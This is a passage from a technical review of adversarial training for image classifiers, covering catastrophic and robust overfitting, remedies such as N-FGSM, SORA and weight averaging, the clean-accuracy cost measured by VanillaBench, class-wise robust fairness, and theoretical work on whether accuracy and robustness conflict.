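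Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (*SORA*, 2026) found this shape in a collapsed network that they had trained with FGSM at 8/255 and then tested with FGSM steps of other sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so a smaller step did more damage than a larger one. They argue that training produces this curve because the attack always lands at about the same distance, which lets the network reduce its training loss by fitting those points alone.

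*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) studied "abnormal" adversarial examples, images that the attack altered to raise the loss but whose loss fell instead. Training on them can distort the decision boundary further, which produces more of them.

Other explanations add to this account or compete with it. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, observed that the collapse mostly affects training under the ℓ∞ norm, and blamed gradients concentrated in a few colour values. They measure concentration with

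PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

where g is the gradient with respect to the picture. PR₁ is roughly the number of values that matter. If nearly all the gradient lies evenly on 30 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values, PR₁ is about 30, and the cosine of the angle between the FGSM step and the gradient is √(30/3,072), or about 0.1. FGSM then moves thousands of values by the full budget although the gradient contains almost no information about them.

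Their comparison of norms is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps also differed in length. The stable ℓ2 run used a budget of 32/255, about 0.125, whereas an ℓ∞ step of 8/255 is about 14 times as long in the ℓ2 norm. Norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ also prevented the collapse when they were close enough to ℓ2, with some loss of robustness, but they shorten the step too. The experiments therefore do not fully separate the effect of the budget's shape from that of the step's length, and a shorter step would also help if curvature were the whole problem.

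*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. The attacker computes each perturbation from the correct label, so on their account the perturbation carries a faint class-specific pattern, which the network learns to recognise instead of resisting the attack. Their main evidence is that collapsed networks classify FGSM-altered training pictures at least as well as clean ones. This fits their account, but a curved loss could also produce it, since the loss at the end of the FGSM step can be lower than at the original picture. Fine-tuning the collapsed networks on clean pictures restored some robustness, but the collapse tended to return.

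### Noise, alignment and shorter steps

Most remedies try to keep the loss close to linear or to vary the size of the attack's perturbations. Adding noise requires the least computation. Wong and colleagues start the attack step from a random point but still clip the result to the perturbation budget. N-FGSM, a later version, uses stronger noise and omits the clipping, so some training examples lie outside the budget.

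*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) introduced GradAlign, which acts on the curvature directly by adding a penalty of one minus the cosine between the gradient at the original picture and the gradient at a random point nearby. For a linear loss, the two gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. Lowering the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. Other regularisers penalise differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered pictures. NuAT penalises these differences across the whole batch at once, using the nuclear norm, a measure of the size of a matrix.

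Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty methods with the same network, schedule and data. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, each an average of three runs at 8/255, are:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 |
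| Free | 75.20 | 44.34 | 1,979 |
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 5,612 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 |

GradAlign took nearly three times as long as N-FGSM and scored 0.2 points higher, less than the variation between runs. NuAT and LIET (which removes label information from the perturbations) came within about half a point of the best multi-step result in roughly 40% of the time. All the single-step methods used weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the parameters, and none beat PGD on CIFAR-10 when PGD used it too. Pan and Yao's statement that good single-step methods "match or surpass" PGD training holds only against PGD without weight averaging.

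The table also doesn't show some collapses. Plain FGSM still scores 37.28% under AutoAttack because Pan and Yao test the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out pictures, which usually comes from before the collapse. This selection can also fail, as it did with ELLE, a regulariser that encourages local linearity. ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which is what three runs would give if two scored about 47% and one about 3%. Its average accuracy under ten-step PGD was still 50.74%, so the failed run was hard to detect from PGD accuracy.

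Remedies that work at 8/255 often fail at larger budgets. At 16/255, Lin's random-start run collapsed in epoch 9 and Zhao and colleagues' in epoch 13. Zhao and colleagues' network finished with 80.80% clean accuracy, 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under AutoAttack. FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from perturbations accumulated over earlier epochs, ended at 0.08% under AutoAttack. Its best checkpoint reached 18.78%, but its clean accuracy was only 30.83%. Zhao and colleagues prevented the random-start method from collapsing by adding a loss term based on how far each perturbation's direction lies from the average for its class. The final network had 14.76% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.34% on clean images. This result gives their backdoor explanation some support, though the term may also have helped by changing how varied the perturbations were.

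A change of dataset can have the same effect as a larger budget. Teymourian and colleagues tested several methods at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. N-FGSM kept 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, and AAER, which regularises Lin's abnormal examples, kept 1.89%. SORA, their own method, kept 35.54%. It estimates how linear the loss is from two gradients that single-step training already computes: g, before the attack step, and g′, after it. If p is the sign of g, the longest step it allows is

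α* = min( α_max, 0.02 / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁) )

For a linear loss, g′ equals g, the fraction p·g′/‖g‖₁ is 1, and SORA allows the maximum step size of 16/255, twice the budget. If the fraction falls to 0.5, the limit is about 10/255, and at 0 it is about 5/255. For each colour value, SORA then draws a random step size between zero and the limit. It uses the estimate from one batch for the next, so it needs no extra passes through the network.

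On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always allowed the maximum and did no better under PGD than N-FGSM. On PathMNIST, removing the adjustment cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. But Teymourian and colleagues chose two of SORA's settings on PathMNIST, and other values of one setting left PGD accuracy near 20%. The comparison is therefore somewhat biased towards SORA, although they report finding no settings that made the rival methods work well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

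Adjusting the step size cannot help if the attack changes the wrong pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies attackers who may alter only a few pixels, but by a large amount. On CIFAR-10, training with 20 attack steps gave 36.2% robust accuracy, while training with one step gave 0.0%. Zhong and colleagues then scaled the one-step changes down towards the original picture, which could reveal a hidden peak in the loss like the one described above. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so the vulnerable points did not lie along that line. GradAlign and adaptive step sizes were ineffective or insufficient against these attacks. Smoothing the loss did help, and they achieved this by replacing all-or-nothing labels with softer ones and by balancing clean against robust error.

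### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Training with multi-step attacks is less prone to sudden collapse, but robust test accuracy can still decline gradually as training continues. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and measured test accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images continued to rise. They found the same pattern, which they named robust overfitting, on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. In ordinary training, by contrast, training for longer usually does little harm to clean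 test accuracy.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. With early stopping alone, plain PGD training matched the gains of almost all the newer algorithms that Rice and colleagues considered, including TRADES. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 could therefore have come from comparing new methods with an overfitted baseline.

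Early stopping adds computation because the program must run a multi-step attack on the held-out pictures at regular intervals. A small held-out set also makes the choice of checkpoint noisy. Pan and Yao used 1,000 pictures for CIFAR-10, which gives a robust accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about why robust accuracy declines. One explanation is a shortage of data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites theoretical results that robust learning can require far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even for simple kinds of data. That explains a gap between training and test accuracy, but it doesn't by itself explain why the gap opens so soon after a cut in the learning rate. Changing the objective doesn't necessarily help either. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports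 that the distributionally robust version based on the Wasserstein distance still overfits, and attributes this mainly to the objective ignoring the error from having a finite sample.

Another explanation is that the network memorises noise. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy to the last one. Between the two, the network lost robustness on some test pictures whose clean versions it still classified correctly. The paper concludes that the network keeps the useful features it has learned but also memorises accidental details of the training pictures, and that an attacker can exploit its sensitivity to those details. The observation rules out a general loss of ability on these test pictures, but it does not show that memorised noise moved the decision boundary.

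*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead attributes the decline to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. It applies the same idea to catastrophic overfitting. In a single-step run, the paper's measure of feature overlap between classes fell to 2.1 as robust accuracy approached zero. Because the two fell together, the loss of shared features could equally be a cause or a consequence of the collapse. Lin proposes a broader explanation, that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve excessive memorisation of particular training patterns.

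Robey and colleagues ran a more direct test. They changed the attacker's loss, which was the suspected cause, and most of the late drop under PGD disappeared. The size of that effect is uncertain, but changing a suspected cause can distinguish between explanations, which tracking a quantity during training cannot do.

### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the parameters, θ̄, and moves it slightly towards the current parameters θ after each update:

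θ̄ ← 0.9995 θ̄ + 0.0005 θ

The training program updates θ as usual, and the engineer tests and deploys θ̄. With this setting, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs in Pan and Yao's experiments. Averaging adds almost no computation because it needs no extra passes through the network.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training with weight averaging was 6.2 points more accurate under AutoAttack than PGD training without it, and 3 points less accurate on clean images. Both versions used the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, so the gain came on top of early stopping. But the gain may not be due to averaging alone. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging and label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, to every method. Since one PGD row evidently lacks averaging, it may lack label smoothing too.

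Averaging also delays catastrophic overfitting. In Pan's FGSM run, the averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD while the current one collapsed. This is partly because the average lags behind the current parameters; 100 batches after a collapse, the new parameters make up only about 5% of it. Among 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and never collapsed in the other seven. Lag cannot easily explain those seven unless the runs failed near the end of training.

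Pan also moved in small steps from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones, measuring the network along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value, but robust accuracy lost between 69% and 77% of its starting value. Training therefore does almost nothing to push the parameters back. This agrees with the curvature explanation, because the training loss is measured under FGSM, which no longer finds the input changes that fool the network. The loss under a stronger attack would have risen steeply along the same path.

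Pan's remedy replaces the current parameters with their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan added this rule to a single-step method with two output regularisers, which had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With the rule, none of four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, close to multi-step PGD with averaging. The rule is sensitive to timing. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, but a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run ended at 7.94%. Pan also notes that seeing no collapses in four runs is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The rule does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well.

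*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) introduced weight perturbation, which aims for parameters that still work well after small changes. After attacking the images, the program shifts the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and applies the update. If the loss rises steeply around the current weights, the gradient at the shifted weights steers training towards a flatter region. By the count used earlier, finding the shift adds one pass of 3 units, so a ten-step update takes 26 units instead of 23, or 13% more. Seeking flatter regions is meant to reduce robust overfitting, because a solution that depends on exact parameter values is more likely to fit peculiarities of the training set.

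*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines stabilisation of this kind with gradual growth. It starts with a smaller network and adds channels during training, so the network has fewer parameters to overfit with in the early stages. Accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 was 51.70% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 56.94% for the grown network, which had about 21% fewer parameters. A version that grew into exactly a ResNet-18 reached 56.52%, so the final architecture accounts for little of the gain. The 51.70% baseline used plain adversarial training, without stabilisation or growth, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

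## How much accuracy adversarial training costs

The ResNet-18 that Pan and Yao trained with multi-step PGD classified 85.35% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. According to *VanillaBench*, a ResNet-18 with standard training reaches 93.02%, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by roughly 7.7 percentage points. Papers on robust training seldom report the accuracy of the same model under standard training. Niklas Bunzel compiled *VanillaBench* to supply this figure for 186 RobustBench models across four tracks, each combining a dataset with a perturbation budget.

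### How the ordinary networks were chosen

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of each robust model with several references. Three came from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results: the best score on each dataset, the median score, and the median of the top ten. The others were the best score up to the year the robust model appeared and the score of an ordinary network with the same architecture.

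Matching the architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel found a match for 184 models, but only 90 of these are direct. For the other 94, nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact architecture, so Bunzel substituted a related one. The average losses, in percentage points of clean accuracy, were:

| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Loss against best ordinary model | Loss against matched architecture | Loss, direct matches only |
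|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

These averages mix old models with new ones. The mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 60.25% for those published in 2020 to 77.35% for those published in 2024 on ImageNet, and from 84.56% to 91.42% on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust models on each track still trail the best ordinary model in clean accuracy, by about 6 points on both CIFAR-10 tracks, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100 (which has small images like CIFAR-10's, but 100 classes).

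The matched figure of 17.47 points for CIFAR-100 is almost certainly too high. Bunzel reports that a robust WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy falls 20.21 points short of its substitute baseline, which puts that baseline at 95.34%. That is the substitute network's score on CIFAR-10. The substitute is a WideResNet-40-8, and 95.34% is very unlikely to be correct for it on CIFAR-100, where an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% and the best ordinary model scores 96.08%. The largest matched loss on the track, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same mistake. The average over direct matches avoids the mistake but covers only ten models.

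Other choices in matching robust models with ordinary ones make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust models on the two ℓ∞ CIFAR tracks used extra training data, and many others trained on millions of generated images, while the ordinary CIFAR networks generally used only the standard training set. On ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from an older training recipe when a better one was available.

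A small loss of clean accuracy can also mean that a defence doesn't work. Among direct matches on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy has the smallest loss, at 2.18 points, but its accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench is only 1.35%.

### The track where robust networks match ordinary ones

On the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 track, three robust WideResNet-70-16s have clean accuracies of 95.51%, 95.54% and 95.74%, slightly above the baseline of 95.34%. That baseline again comes from a smaller network, WideResNet-40-8, used as a substitute for one of the same size.

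Among direct matches, the robust network that comes closest to its ordinary counterpart is a WideResNet-28-10 with 95.16% clean accuracy. That is 0.84 points below the 96.00% that Bunzel took from the original WideResNet paper, but 0.38 points above the 94.78% that Croce and colleagues list for their own ordinary WideResNet-28-10. The two ordinary networks differ by 1.22 points, so whether the robust one lost or gained accuracy depends on which of them it is compared with. The best networks may lose almost no accuracy at this budget, but the comparison is too coarse to settle the matter, particularly since the robust network came from work that trains on generated images.

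None of these networks is close to the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, which scores 99.50%. The nearest is 3.76 points behind.

### Checking the robust accuracies

The captions to Bunzel's charts don't match the rest of the paper. One gives the range of robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track as 27–64%, but the text reports a model at 75.28%, and RobustBench has entries from 0.00% to that same figure under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-100 the caption gives 16–54%, while the range in RobustBench is 18.95–44.78%. Some reference scores also differ between the captions and the tables. For example, the median of the top ten on CIFAR-10 is 99.44% in the caption and 99.28% in the table. The captions probably describe an earlier version of the data.

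The extremes in the tables match the leaderboard. The largest loss, 54.77 points, comes from a small certified network with 44.73% clean accuracy and is weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training.

Even the 75.28% overstates the record. It belongs to a WideResNet-94-16 with an added operation, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the values inside the network. An adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. The same network without MeanSparse has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so on current evidence MeanSparse made it slightly less robust. Bunzel names a MeanSparse network as the most robust on all four tracks, but each loses first place when networks are ranked by accuracy under the best known attack. The networks that replace them have clean accuracies within 0.2 points of theirs, so the estimated loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training hardly changes.

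The leaderboard is also incomplete. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a network with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 3.74 points below that of the best ordinary model, a smaller loss than for any ℓ∞ model in Bunzel's data. On CIFAR-100 the network reached 82.45% and 44.07%, with clean accuracy 13.6 points below that of the best ordinary model. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) claims a robust accuracy 11.4 points above the previous ℓ∞ record, using a very large network and about a billion training images. RobustBench's ImageNet table doesn't include this result.

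### One robust network, several baselines

The MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 has 93.60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the scores in *VanillaBench*, its loss can be anything from less than nothing to almost six points:

| Ordinary reference | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust network's difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.02 | +0.58 |
| Best score listed up to 2018 | 93.57 | +0.03 |
| WideResNet-40-8 | 95.34 | −1.74 |
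| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.00 | −2.40 |
| Median score listed | 98.90 | −5.30 |
| Best score listed | 99.50 | −5.90 |

Out of 1,000 clean pictures, the robust network gets 64 wrong, the ResNet-18 gets 70 wrong and the best ordinary model gets 5 wrong. Replacing the ResNet-18 with the robust network would therefore add robustness without losing accuracy on clean pictures, but using it instead of the best ordinary model would produce nearly thirteen times as many errors.

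The right baseline depends on the question. A company choosing a model should compare it with whatever it would use instead. A researcher studying the effect of adversarial training itself needs an ordinary network with the same architecture, training data and recipe. The best scores are a poor baseline for that purpose because many come from models pre-trained on very large outside image collections. Bunzel tried to exclude such models with a filter for extra data, but the filter evidently misses some. With the filter on, the best ImageNet score remains 91.00%, achieved by CoCa, which was pre-trained on a very large set of images from outside ImageNet.

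The 2018 reference of 93.57% has a different fault. It was not the best score of its time, because the original WideResNet paper had reported 96.00% two years earlier. The website's leaderboards for the two CIFAR datasets hold only 20 to 22 entries each, and a single missing network can shift a reference by several points.

### How the cost grows with the budget

Lin trained one architecture, a PreActResNet-18, with ten-step PGD at four ℓ∞ budgets. Accuracy under AutoAttack at each budget was:

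| Budget | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 46.95 | 23.78 |
| 12/255 | 33.30 | 15.61 |
| 16/255 | 22.29 | 10.93 |
| 32/255 | 11.48 | 4.13 |

A classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would score 10%, with or without an attack. At 32/255, PGD training did barely better than that.

Some of this decline is unavoidable. With colour values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 (about 128/255) lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier without random components gives that grey picture one answer, which is right for at most one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. At that budget, a network that gives all ten classes equal probability for every picture minimises the worst-case loss, so learning to tell clean pictures apart cannot lower the min-max objective any further. Lin's largest budget is only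 a quarter of this, so the grey picture does not by itself explain the collapse to 11.48%.

Robust accuracy falls as the budget grows partly because the attack gets stronger, so Lin's figures do not isolate the loss of accuracy on clean images. Networks that Croce and colleagues list under both CIFAR-10 threat models give a rough idea of that loss. A ResNet-50 from the Robustness library, a software package for adversarial training, has 90.83% clean accuracy when trained for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 87.03% when trained for the generally more demanding ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For a WideResNet-34-10 trained with adversarial weight perturbation, the figures are 88.51% and 85.36%. The two budgets differ in shape as well as size, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of ε.

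The linear classifier used earlier to illustrate the min-max objective shows how a larger budget can lower clean performance. Dropping its weaker inputs made it more robust but reduced its margin on the unaltered example. Researchers disagree about whether every robust classifier must ignore useful evidence in this way.

### Robust fairness

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. Robust fairness means having similar robust accuracy in every class. Xu and colleagues showed in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) that adversarial training can produce serious disparities between classes in both clean and robust accuracy. Benz and colleagues found gaps in robust accuracy of more than 30 points between classes, according to *GF-Score* (2026). These gaps occur even when every class has the same number of training images, so class imbalance cannot fully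 explain them.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 ships under a 20-step PGD attack, but only 21.2% on cats. An average of about 50% describes neither class well, and an attacker who can choose which pictures to alter would do best to choose cats.

They attribute this to some classes looking more alike than others. Under attack, the network mostly confuses cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another. An ordinarily trained network also represents cats as close to dogs, birds and deer, so adversarial training probably amplifies an existing difficulty. The standard objective doesn't correct this because it minimises the average loss, in which a gain on ships counts as much as an equal gain on cats.

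Most remedies give the weaker classes more weight. Xu and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a robust network with weights and margins adjusted for each class. A later method, CFA, varies the strength of the training attack by class. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) instead adds a penalty based on the robust confusion matrix, a table of how often attacked images from each class receive each wrong label.

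The method of Zhi and colleagues, CODAT, applies distributionally robust optimisation to the classes. An imaginary opponent chooses the class weights that make the weighted loss as high as possible, within a limit η on how far the weights may depart from equality. If R is the list of average adversarial losses, one for each class, the highest loss the opponent can cause is

mean(R) + √( η · Var(R) )

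Training minimises this quantity, so it penalises differences between classes as well as a high average. Suppose three classes have losses of 1, 1.5 and 2, and η is 0.24. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 1/6, so the objective is 1.5 + √(0.24 × 1/6) = 1.7. The class weights are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the hardest class has four times as much influence on the update as the easiest.

The formula is exact only while all the weights are positive. If η were 0.96 in this example, the easiest class would get a weight of about −0.07, and training would push its loss up. Zhi and colleagues typically set η below 1, which does not by itself rule out negative weights.

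On CIFAR-10, CODAT raised the accuracy of the worst class under AutoAttack from 18.80% to 32.30%, compared with plain PGD training. Average robust accuracy fell only from 47.01% to 46.57%, but average clean accuracy fell more, from 83.81% to 80.62%. TRADES, which does not treat weak classes specially, raised the worst class to 24.50% and had the highest average robust accuracy, 49.52%.

CODAT's advantage over other fairness methods is less certain. WAT, an earlier method that focuses on the worst class, reached 30.90% on that class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so CODAT's lead of 1.4 points is 14 images, about what sampling error would produce. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 test images per class, the worst class improved from 1% under plain PGD training to 2% under CODAT, a difference of one image.

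### What robust training gives back

Engineers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to another task, which is called transfer learning. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman and colleagues compared robust and ordinary networks as starting points for 12 classification tasks, object detection and instance segmentation, which marks the outline of each object. The robust networks consistently matched or outperformed the ordinary ones, despite lower ImageNet accuracy.

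That loss on ImageNet can be large. A ResNet-50 from this work, trained at 4/255, has 64.02% clean accuracy, compared with 76.52% for the ordinary ResNet-50 that Croce and colleagues list. Accuracy on the original dataset is therefore an incomplete measure of how useful a network's features are on other tasks. The benefit is limited to people who adapt the network to a new task and doesn't extend to those who need it to classify ImageNet pictures.

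Croce and colleagues also mention interpretability, citing Tsipras and colleagues among others. The gradient of the loss with respect to a picture, displayed as an image, usually looks like noise for an ordinary network but tends to follow visible edges and shapes for a robust one. A possible reason comes from the linear case, where the gradient is proportional to the weights and robust training shrinks the weights on inputs that carry little evidence. But a gradient that looks sensible to a person doesn't prove that they understand the network's decision.

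Results on naturally degraded pictures are mixed. CIFAR-10-C contains test pictures with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 classifies 73.46% of them correctly, while two adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16s reach 82.82% and 88.23%. Both are much larger and had extra training data, so adversarial training does not account for all of the improvement, but Croce and colleagues say it helps on average.

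Adversarial training does not help with fog. On 1,000 pictures with the heaviest fog, the ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three networks trained for the ℓ∞ budget scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The average benefit also does not reliably carry over to ImageNet. On the corrupted version of that dataset, an ordinary ResNet-50 has 39.48% accuracy, and a wider, robust WideResNet-50-2 from Salman and colleagues has 36.09%.

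## Whether the accuracy cost is unavoidable

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by about 8 points. This loss is unavoidable if accuracy and robustness conflict in the data themselves, but a better method could remove it if it comes from a shortage of training images, the training procedure or the way researchers define robustness. Each explanation is supported by a proof or an experiment, but the proofs concern data much simpler than photographs.

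### A distribution where the conflict is provable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the argument has three premises:

1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
2. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Given the label, the features are independent.
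3. The attacker can change every feature by at least 2η, enough to reverse the weak ones.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03y, so that its sign is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same budget hardly affects the strong feature, which is either 1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

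Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δp / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 19, or 19%. The reason can be seen in a set of 10,000 examples, where the strong feature matches the label in 9,500 and contradicts it in 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 errors. Even if all of them fall among those 500, its predictions must follow the weak features on the other 400, or 80% of the 500.

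The attacker now reverses the weak features of the 9,500. These examples now look the same as contradictory examples from the opposite class, so the classifier follows the weak features on 80% of them and gets those wrong, leaving at most 1,900 correct. In the remaining 500 examples, every feature now points to the wrong class, and the classifier gets them all wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 1,900 out of 10,000.

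Lowering clean accuracy to 96% raises the limit on robust accuracy to 76%, and at 95% both accuracies can be 95%. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the limit by 19 points. More data would not raise the limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

Photographs may not satisfy these premises. The first implies that only fragile evidence can settle 5% of examples. But people recognise photographs despite tiny changes to the colour values, which suggests that robust evidence is usually sufficient. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile evidence that people ignore. They add that, even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may depend on fragile features and lose accuracy when training removes them. This second reply is a weaker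 claim, because a different network might still avoid the loss.

The second premise makes the classes overlap, since a normal distribution is unbounded and any set of weak feature values could come from either class. The third requires a perturbation budget large enough to reverse the weak features, which is hard to check for photographs because nobody has a list of their features.

### How far apart the classes lie

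Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the conflict is not inherent in standard image datasets, because pictures from different classes lie too far apart. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled pictures, with colour values from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
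|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet contains pictures from a subset of the ImageNet classes. A few duplicated or very noisy pictures are exceptions to the separation, including three of the 73,257 training pictures in SVHN.

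Yang and colleagues also proved that if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An attacker who moves an input by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays correct.

The proof requires the complete classes to be separated, but the measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 means only that two pictures differ by at least 54/255 in at least one of their 3,072 colour values, and unrelated photographs almost always do. The toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier is both accurate and robust on it. If we drew 60,000 examples from it, using the numbers above, the closest two with different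 labels would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature, which is at least 50 times the budget, because 10,000 noisy features nearly always include one that differs widely.

Separation within a dataset therefore guarantees only that there is a classifier that is correct and robust on those pictures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution unless the dataset represents it well. Their measurements do rule out one simple explanation for the accuracy cost, that the benchmarks contain many nearly identical pictures with different labels.

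Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. Applying the nearest-class rule exactly requires every possible member of each class, and a training set contains only a sample. A CIFAR-10 test picture lies at least 0.220 from every training picture with a different label, but it may lie just as far from those with the same label. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of distributions on which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learning algorithm always finds a perfectly accurate one. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem shows that these two facts together do not guarantee that any algorithm can learn a robust classifier.

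Yang and colleagues' own networks show a similar gap between training and test accuracy. Under a ten-step PGD attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of the training pictures correctly but only 43.51% of the test pictures. The network can therefore represent a function that is accurate and robust on the pictures it has seen, but it generalises poorly to new ones.

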